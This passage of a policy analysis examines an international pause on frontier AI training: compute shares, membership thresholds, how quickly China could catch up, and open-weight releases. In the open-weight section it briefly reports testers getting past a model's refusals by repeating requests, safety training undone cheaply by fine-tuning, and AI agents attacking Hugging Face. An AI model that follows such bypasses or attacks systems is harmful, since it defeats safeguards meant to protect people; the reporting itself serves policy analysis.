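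None of the three environmental treaties lapses when a large member leaves. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and the agreement still binds the others. A pause would probably need a second threshold, below which the remaining members could resume training. Otherwise a government deciding whether to sign would have to worry about being left in a pause that its main rival had quit.

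### Who has the compute?

People often say that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent. These figures describe May 2025 and come from a dataset of large computing clusters compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* repeats them without a date, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) labels them "2025-26 estimates". The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

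Newer estimates use customs records and data on domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent up to June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The American share is growing, and Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, which relays the same research, puts it at 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

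A treaty that counted chips rather than computing power would nearly double China's share. China received about 18 per cent of the chips, but they are weaker and amount to less than 10 per cent of the computing power.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent.

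The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and both could be large. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common measure. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied another fifth in November 2026, though it calls its numbers illustrative.

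Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam shows how hard it is to assign compute to a country. Oracle is an American company, and ChinaTalk lists the data centre among the sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that where a firm is headquartered or operates is not enough to establish that a government controls the activity. A pause treaty would have to specify which government is responsible for stopping a training run in Batam.

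### The smallest groups that reach 90 and 95 per cent

By location, the United States and China together have about 82 per cent. A threshold above 28 per cent cannot be met without the United States, and one above 90 per cent cannot be met without China. At exactly 90 per cent, a treaty without China would need every other country to join.

The United States and China would not be enough on their own. The European Union had somewhat under 5 per cent in the older data, which would bring the total to roughly 87 per cent. The Hindi news site ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6 per cent. A 90 per cent threshold would therefore require the United States, China, the European Union and two or three other countries with many data centres, such as India and Malaysia. Reaching 95 per cent would require well over half of the share held outside the United States, China and the European Union.

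By ownership, the five American companies are 19 points short of 90 per cent. Oracle, the smallest of them, has only about 5 per cent, and no company outside the group appears to have more, so at least four more owners would have to join to reach 90 per cent, and at least five to reach 95. These minimums of nine and ten companies are almost certainly too low, because SpaceXAI had only about 3 per cent and China's 5 per cent is split among many companies.

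The companies that train the leading models use too little of the world's AI compute to bring a pause contract with a 90 per cent threshold into effect by themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI were using at the end of 2025, which add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million, so the five used less than a third of it.

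### How much would be left outside?

Ninety or 95 per cent of compute sounds like nearly everything. To see what the remainder could do, compare it with a known training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, on 16,384 H100s for about three months, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*. With a world total of 20 million, the sums are:

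| Share inside the pause | H100-equivalents left outside | Runs like Llama 3.1 possible at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2 million | About 120 |
| 95 per cent | 1 million | About 60 |
| 99 per cent | 200,000 | About 12 |
| 99.9 per cent | 20,000 | 1 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower world total, 17.1 million, which would reduce these numbers by about a seventh.

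Frontier training runs have grown since 2024, but the compute left outside a pause would be enough for a much larger run. A run 100 times the size of Llama 3.1's would take about five months on a million H100s, or about ten weeks on two million. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval 0.8 to 1.7 million) for all purposes, including serving customers, and OpenAI about 1.7 million (1.3 to 2.2 million). A 95 per cent threshold would therefore leave out almost as much compute as Anthropic was using, and a 90 per cent threshold would leave out more than OpenAI was using.

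Whether a stock of chips could be used for a frontier training run depends on who has it. A million chips under one determined government could be enough, but the same number would be of little use if they were scattered over forty countries in small clusters already busy with other work. Even a single government might have trouble using them together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI.

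The remainder would also grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales continued during the pause, 5 per cent of the world's compute would soon equal far more than a million H100s.

A safer rule would limit the absolute amount of compute any single outsider can gather. The number of members needed then depends on the limit. If a dangerous run takes a million H100s, the pause needs the United States, China and perhaps the European Union. If 20,000 are enough, it needs dozens of countries, since even India's 1.6 per cent share comes to about 320,000 H100s. The experiments have not established the threshold, so who has to sign is open to dispute.

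### Counting developers instead

A treaty could ignore shares of the world's chips and require the governments of all capable developers to join. The employees' proposal of May 2026 listed seven companies, all of them American or Chinese or with American or Chinese owners. That list is much shorter than a list of the owners of 90 per cent of the world's chips, and the approach leaves out compute unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Meta and Google, for example, use many of their chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

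A count of developers would also include those that use chips in other countries. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories built six leading models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle. A count by location would assign the rented chips to Malaysia or Indonesia.

But a list of developers leaves out those that aren't capable yet. If the seven companies stopped, their researchers could found an eighth and rent chips from a cloud company in a country outside the treaty. Chips are harder to produce quickly than new companies. The best rule would probably start the pause once the named developers had joined, and continue it only while the compute outside the pause stayed below a limit.

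### A core of two or everybody?

The United States and China have most of the compute and almost all the leading developers. Three-quarters of the researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 worked for employers in one of the two countries, according to a study that Newsroom America mentions. The laboratory games with pairs suggested that two parties can trust each other to take part more easily than a large group can. The Paris Agreement offers some encouragement, because the two countries joined on the same day in September 2016 and the agreement took effect two months later. But it let each country choose its own target, so joining it was much easier than halting frontier training would be.

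A pause by the United States and China alone would leave out 18 per cent of the world's compute, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Part of this is in data centres that American companies own abroad. An American law could forbid those companies to use the chips, or rent them out, for frontier training. The rest belongs to companies and governments that would have had no say in the agreement. The Cornell professor Aditya Vashistha argues that the billions of people outside the two countries deserve a say in how AI is governed. If Washington and Beijing settle the terms alone, other governments may feel little obligation to enforce them.

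Requiring every state to join would answer that complaint, but it would give each state, even those with nothing to pause, the bargaining power that Russia had over Kyoto. The two governments could instead start a pause between themselves, open it to everyone, and require membership only of countries whose compute exceeds an agreed limit. A country could stay out by keeping its compute just below the limit, but if the limit was low enough, it couldn't train a frontier model.

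## How fast could a state outside the pause catch up?

If the United States and its allies paused and China did not, Chinese developers would first have to catch up with the American models. To go further, they would have to make new discoveries themselves, and building a lead large enough to matter would take longer still. People who warn that a pause would hand China the lead seldom separate these stages, which could be years apart.

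Nobody knows how large a lead has to be to matter. American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, and the United States has not gained decisive power over China as a result. A Chinese lead of the same size might be equally harmless with models like today's. It would be more dangerous if AI were doing most AI research, because China could then use its better models to widen the lead.

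### How far behind are Chinese models?

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, whose capabilities index has shown gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The lag was six months overall, but only four in hacking and other cyber tasks.

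The estimates from the autumn are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap has probably widened since. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November). Both figures fit Amodei's statement that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

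Other reports put the gap close to zero. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year.

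### Why the measurements disagree

Some tests are too easy to separate good models. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, but a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
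| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Public programming problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Unpublished programming problems (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models score nearly perfectly on the mathematics test, so it shows no gap between them. The gap is widest on PortBench, which CAISI has kept private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but on an uncontaminated test of its own, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

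The lag also differs by skill. Kimi K3 led in front-end coding, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

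The lag is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a strong model, and it grows until the next one. According to Tom's Hardware, by November Kimi K3's successor scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap came from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

Even a good index gives only a rough estimate of how many months a model lags behind the frontier. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. That range equals more than five months of progress at the frontier, so the index can't reliably distinguish a six-month lag from an eight-month one for any single model.

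These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI, for example, had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it canceled the release in September. If American companies paused while holding unreleased models that were better than their public ones, Chinese developers would be further behind than the measured lag suggests, unless they also had equally good unreleased models.

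### What followers get from leaders

ChinaTalk describes Chinese laboratories as "drafting", like a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. Drafting includes distillation, but also using stolen secrets, blog posts about promising techniques and ideas picked up at parties in San Francisco. Chinese laboratories can also train on the same specialised datasets and practice environments as American ones, at lower cost.

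Those datasets and environments are used in the later stages of training, which now take much more of the compute than before. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that their share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic has risen from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining's share has fallen from 67 per cent to 7. She considers China's industry for this kind of data much less developed than the American one.

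People disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese laboratories' success. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fake accounts to collect its models' outputs. Several of China's leading laboratories deny relying on distillation, and *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, does not treat it as the major factor in their success. American companies have been making distillation harder, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with the new defences. If distillation matters as much as its critics think, the Chinese lag should grow over the coming months. If the lag doesn't grow, a pause would probably slow Chinese developers less than ChinaTalk expects.

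During a pause, American companies would still be selling their existing models, so Chinese developers could keep distilling from them until they caught up and had no better models to copy. The paused companies could make copying harder by restricting access to their best models, but this would cost them income at a time when they had no new products.

Chinese developers could also keep reading American research, unless the pause stopped publication too, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

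Hiring researchers from American institutions has not helped China much so far. According to Qian, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. A long pause could make American laboratories less attractive, though, because researchers who wanted to build more capable models would have to work in a country that was still training them.

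Finally, followers gain from better training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, reaching the same performance would take an eighth as much compute after two years; at the ends of the range, it would take between about a third and a twenty-eighth. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since the paused companies have produced many of these improvements.

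### How many chips could China use?

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits its AI industry. Wang thinks the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times.

China's own production is small by comparison. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder, Huawei will reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still rise as its share falls. If Nvidia's figure grew 2.5-fold over that year, Huawei's would grow by a quarter.

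To see what 4 per cent could mean for training, suppose Nvidia's chips for 2026 total 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Huawei's would total 800,000, or two-thirds of what Anthropic was using then. This could be enough to supply one large developer if Huawei's chips worked well together in large numbers. But each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model, according to Tom's Hardware.

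Foreign chips matter a great deal to China. Smuggled and rented chips account for roughly half of its compute, according to estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. The US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on renting. The Trump administration has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a chip below the top of the range, but Beijing has avoided buying it to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

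A pause could unintentionally make more chips available to Chinese developers. American companies that stopped training would need fewer chips, so manufacturers and cloud companies would look for other customers. Data centres in Asia already have spare capacity because of the new rental rules. If a pausing government let Chinese developers have those chips, it would speed up the rival it feared.

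### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the leader stops completely and the follower, a state outside the pause, starts L months behind. The follower moves at a fraction k of the frontier's old pace, so at k = 0.5 it needs two months to make one month's worth of the old progress. It catches up after L/k months. After a pause of D months, it leads by kD − L months of progress at the old pace.

With L = 7 and k = 0.5, the follower draws level after 14 months and leads by five months after two years. On Epoch AI's index, five months of progress is about six points, while Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about eight. The result changes a lot with both numbers:

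| Starting lag (L) | Follower's pace (k) | Draws level after | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.25 | 16 months | 2 months ahead |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | 8 months ahead |
| 4 months | 1 | 4 months | 20 months ahead |
| 7 months | 0.25 | 28 months | 1 month behind |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 14 months | 5 months ahead |
| 7 months | 1 | 7 months | 17 months ahead |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 48 months | 6 months behind |
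| 12 months | 0.5 | 24 months | Level |
| 12 months | 1 | 12 months | 12 months ahead |

The lag is easier to estimate than the pace. Chinese developers have moved at about the same pace as the American ones they follow (a k of about 1), because the gap has not changed much on average. We can only guess how fast they would move alone, but ChinaTalk's estimate that they would be about seven months further behind without drafting gives some idea. If that extra lag had built up evenly over the 42 months since GPT-4, their independent pace would be 35/42 of the frontier's, or a k of about 0.83. If it had built up in a single year, k would be about 0.42. A k of 0.5 is therefore towards the low end, and 0.25 is plausible only if a severe chip shortage slowed China further.

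Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. That is correct if China advances during the pause as fast as the United States did before it. If China advances at half that speed, the United States could stop for twice as long as its lead before China drew level.

The model is too simple in holding k constant, because drafting would continue until the follower caught up. If L = 7 and k is 1 until China catches up and 0.5 afterwards, China would draw level after seven months instead of 14, and would lead by 8.5 months after two years. This is worse for the United States in the first year than a constant k of 0.5, but China would still take much longer to build a large lead than to catch up. It would need 21 months from the start of the pause to lead by seven months, as the United States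 has done.

A leader that slows down keeps its lead longer than one that pauses. If American companies continued at half their old speed and Chinese ones at three-quarters, a seven-month gap would close in 28 months. If both moved at half speed, it would never close. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute, or on using AI for research, to reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each step took ten times as much, a company that halved its compute would fall back by less than a third of a step.

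ChinaTalk is more confident about delayed releases. If distillation speeds up Chinese laboratories by six months, and American companies hold back their models for six months longer, Chinese developers have older models to copy and the gap may hardly change. This reasoning doesn't extend to a full pause, because the American companies would have no better models waiting to be released.

### What AI-driven research would do to the pace

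A constant k becomes less realistic as AI models do more of the research. Once the follower reached the frozen frontier, its own models would be as useful for research as the leader's had been. Suppose that k is 0.5 until then and 2 afterwards. China would still draw level after 14 months, but after two years it would be 20 months ahead instead of five months. An American government that waited for clear evidence of a Chinese lead might find the lead already growing faster than it could respond.

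Access to chips would limit this acceleration. Parrack argues that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the American compute advantage should matter more as AI improves. China's k would then rise more slowly than in the example. But a full pause would suspend that advantage, unless it allowed research without frontier training.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A single Chinese project using all of them would have had more computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic was using, but less than half of what Google owned.

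### Holdouts other than China

Few other states could catch up as China might. France has Mistral AI, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025. OpenAI had passed that level eight months earlier, and the best American model was by then about 12 points ahead, equal to ten months of progress at the recent pace. The whole European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a French project would probably depend on rented chips.

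A state without a strong AI company could start from an open-weight model, since the best of these have trailed closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026. But it would have few chips and researchers of its own, and with L = 4 and k = 0.1, it would need 40 months to catch up. A wealthy state could shorten that by hiring people from the paused companies and renting chips for them, so the length of its safe period would depend more on other countries' cooperation than on its own industry.

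If the United States were the holdout, it would already be ahead. A year after everyone else paused, its lead over China could have grown from seven months to 19 months if American companies kept up their old pace without foreign competition.

### Could the paused states resume in time?

The paused states could restart before a rival overtakes them. Suppose restarting takes six months, including training, and they want a new model ready when China draws level. With L = 7 and k = 0.5, they would have to restart after eight months, when China would still be three months behind. With k = 1, they would have to restart after one month, so a pause long enough to be useful would mean accepting that China would draw level or go ahead for a while.

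The paused states would also need to know how fast China was moving. Government evaluators can work quickly once a model is public. The British and American institutes, for example, published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. But if China kept its best models secret, the paused states would have to judge its progress from intelligence, chip purchases and data-centre construction, and might notice advances months late.

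American companies that fell a few months behind might be able to catch up. If China sold access to its new models or published them, American companies could study and distil them, as Chinese companies do now, and they would have several times as many chips as their Chinese competitors. They could restart faster if they had kept their researchers on alignment and product work during the pause, as Irving suggests. If they had also stopped buying chips, they would have lost some of their advantage in compute. And if China's models were already speeding up its research, restarting might not be enough, because the frontier would be advancing faster than it was before the pause.

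## What if a state outside the pause releases open-weight models?

A state outside a pause can keep its best models private, sell access to them, or let its companies release them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Most of China's leading developers already release open-weight models, and Beijing encourages open-source AI, so if China didn't join a pause, the participating states would probably have to deal with new releases.

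### Why publishing differs from catching up in private

If a Chinese company trained a stronger model and kept it private, the paused states would have one government to watch and bargain with. If the company published the model, every government, business and criminal group with the right hardware could have it within days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. A developer permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because people can copy them and run them on private computers.

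The safeguards that remain are easy to remove or bypass. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, using one graphics processor. AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. It occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got round this by asking a few more times.

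Publishing a model's weights also spares other developers most of the cost of building one like it. DeepSeek spent about 2.79 million chip-hours training V3, whose weights it published in December 2024. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 more, according to the company's 2025 paper in *Nature*. At $2 per chip-hour, training V3 cost $5.6 million and the further training cost $294,000. A developer starting from V3's weights could have avoided about 95 per cent of the combined computing cost. The dollar figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of chips.

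The saving might be smaller today, because leading companies now use a much larger share of their compute for the later stages of training. Making a published model much more capable could be expensive. But the model has already been through its developer's later training, and someone who wants to adapt it for hacking doesn't have to make it better at everything.

Adapting an open-weight model takes little compute, which makes it harder to say how much compute a pause can safely leave uncovered. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the world's AI compute, could have done R1's further training in less than eight hours. Outsiders with too little compute to build a frontier model could therefore still adapt one.

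### How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the year to July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported Xiaomi's comparison of three of them on Artificial Analysis's index, and VentureBeat gave a score for DeepSeek's:

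| Model | Developer | Weights published | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September | 46.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | By September | 39 |

The best closed models scored 53 early that month. American companies also release open-weight models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

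In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long each open-weight release took to match a score that a public closed model had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind. On the index he used, whose scores can be compared over time, Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 by 3 December.

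The four-month average lag that Epoch AI reported in May equals eight points on its own index, and it covers a much shorter period than the seven-month average for Chinese models. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference on difficult work. The research firm SemiAnalysis published a test in November, called GDPx, made up of tasks in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 per cent of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4 per cent and GLM-5.3 only 2.7 per cent, according to the Vietnamese site CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*

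In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on simulated attacks with many steps it only matched one that was almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The gap had apparently not narrowed further by October, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

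Open models may be further behind in biology. Tencent says its new Hy4, whose weights it plans to publish, scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of experiment design, well below the leading models. This is one company's test of its own model, so it is weak evidence about other open models.

### What publication would do to a pause

If open-weight models kept improving at half the frontier's old pace during a pause, their four-month lag would be gone after eight months. Anyone could then run a model as good as the members' best, without monitoring or safeguards. Once open models surpassed that level, the pause would no longer limit what the most careless user could run. It would still have gained some time, because the whole frontier would have moved faster without it.

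Some of the harm would come before open models caught up. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers have used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (cited in Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

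A pause would also reduce the head start that defenders have now. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses for several months before open models are good enough to exploit them. If closed models stopped improving, each improvement in open models would shorten that head start, until attackers and defenders had equally good models.

Meanwhile, the paused companies would lose customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, reported in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 per cent as much. Closed companies usually widen the gap again with their next release, which a pause would prevent. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the programming and other tasks behind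 Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. The paused companies could cut prices because they would spend less on training, and customers with the hardest work would probably stay longest.

Executives in this position would press their governments to let them resume training, and security agencies might join them. Hackers would have the published model whether or not American companies were training. But leaving the pause could give a government newer models of its own, which might win back customers and restore the defenders' head start. Governments would be tempted to leave after a serious attack, even if the pause hadn't caused it.

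Member states could also benefit from the holdout's progress without leaving the pause. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, with some government funding, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. If both countries joined a pause, their developers could keep improving their models by adopting each new Chinese release, unless the agreement also covered adapting other developers' models.

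### Why the effect might be smaller

Without new frontier models to follow, open models might take much longer than eight months to catch up, especially if the paused companies had better, unreleased models. A one-year pause could then end before open models caught up.

Large-scale use still needs chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download that needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors, CafeF reports. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A country with few chips could download the best model in the world and still be unable to serve it to millions of people or run thousands of AI researchers. The need for chips offers some reassurance about recursive self-improvement, which requires many of them,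 but very little about hacking. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

A holdout that publishes its models also gives away much of its own advantage. American companies could build on the published weights when they resumed training, which weakens the argument that a pause would give China the lead. Moonshot keeps some advantage, because it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights, and very large operators have to negotiate terms with it.

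Developers may stop releasing weights as their models become more valuable. Open release suits a company that is behind and short of chips, because more people can use its model on their own computers than the company could serve itself. A company that took the lead during a pause would have a more valuable model to sell, and so less reason to give it away. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has already released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

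Beijing could also restrict publication. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that draft rules of 16 October would require companies to get licences to export the weights of China's most powerful models. The draft would streamline licensing for open-source releases, for example by granting licences automatically. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, but is not stopping them now.

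Counting on this would be unwise. On 3 December the Chinese company MiniMax unveiled M4, a model about as large as Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. If Chinese developers kept their best models private, criminals would find it harder to get them, but China could build a lead that the paused states couldn't close by copying those models.

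### What the paused states could do

An agreement could forbid its members to publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability. That would stop Meta or Amazon from giving outsiders a better model to build on, but it wouldn't bind the holdout. The members could ask the holdout only to withhold the weights of models that fail agreed tests for dangerous abilities, which would leave it free to keep training. A state that refused to pause might accept this, because criminals could use a published model against it too.

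There are signs that China might be interested. Its Commerce Ministry cites attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for the draft controls, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before release. Tencent did so partly by removing hacking material from the training data. That is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, but someone with the weights could still train the model on such material. No promise would affect models that are already public, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that China's draft also exempts them.

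Governments could instead ban cloud companies from running the holdout's models, and sites such as Hugging Face from distributing them. Few businesses own servers large enough for the biggest models, so this would protect the paused companies from much of the competition. It would do less for safety, because it wouldn't reach copies on private servers, cloud companies in other countries or Chinese download sites such as AtomGit, which has more than 11 million registered users, according to Xinhua. Criminals would ignore the ban, and defenders who obeyed it would lose useful tools. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports.

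Defensive preparation helps regardless of who publishes a model. Software companies can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox. The paused companies could lend defenders their best models and spare chips before open models catch up. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Better software security also wouldn't stop someone from using a published model to help make a biological weapon. Vaccines and DNA order screening might, but they would take much longer to put in place than a Firefox update.

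## What has the United States government said about pausing?

Since early 2025, the Trump administration has opposed slowing AI, though its officials give different reasons. Some refuse to stop while China continues, some reject control by international bodies, and Trump often seems to reject any limit. China could address the first objection by also stopping, but no offer it made would satisfy someone who rejects all limits.

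### Paris, the AI Action Plan and the United Nations

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's approach at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance was attacking regulation, especially Europe's, rather than a pause, and he wanted international rules that would help AI develop. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, since the rules might mainly benefit the company.

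Three months later Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He was doubtful about pausing alone but didn't rule out a joint pause.

The White House declared in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes the White House's demand that private companies be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". A pause would defeat the plan's purpose, although the White House did not say what it would do if China stopped.

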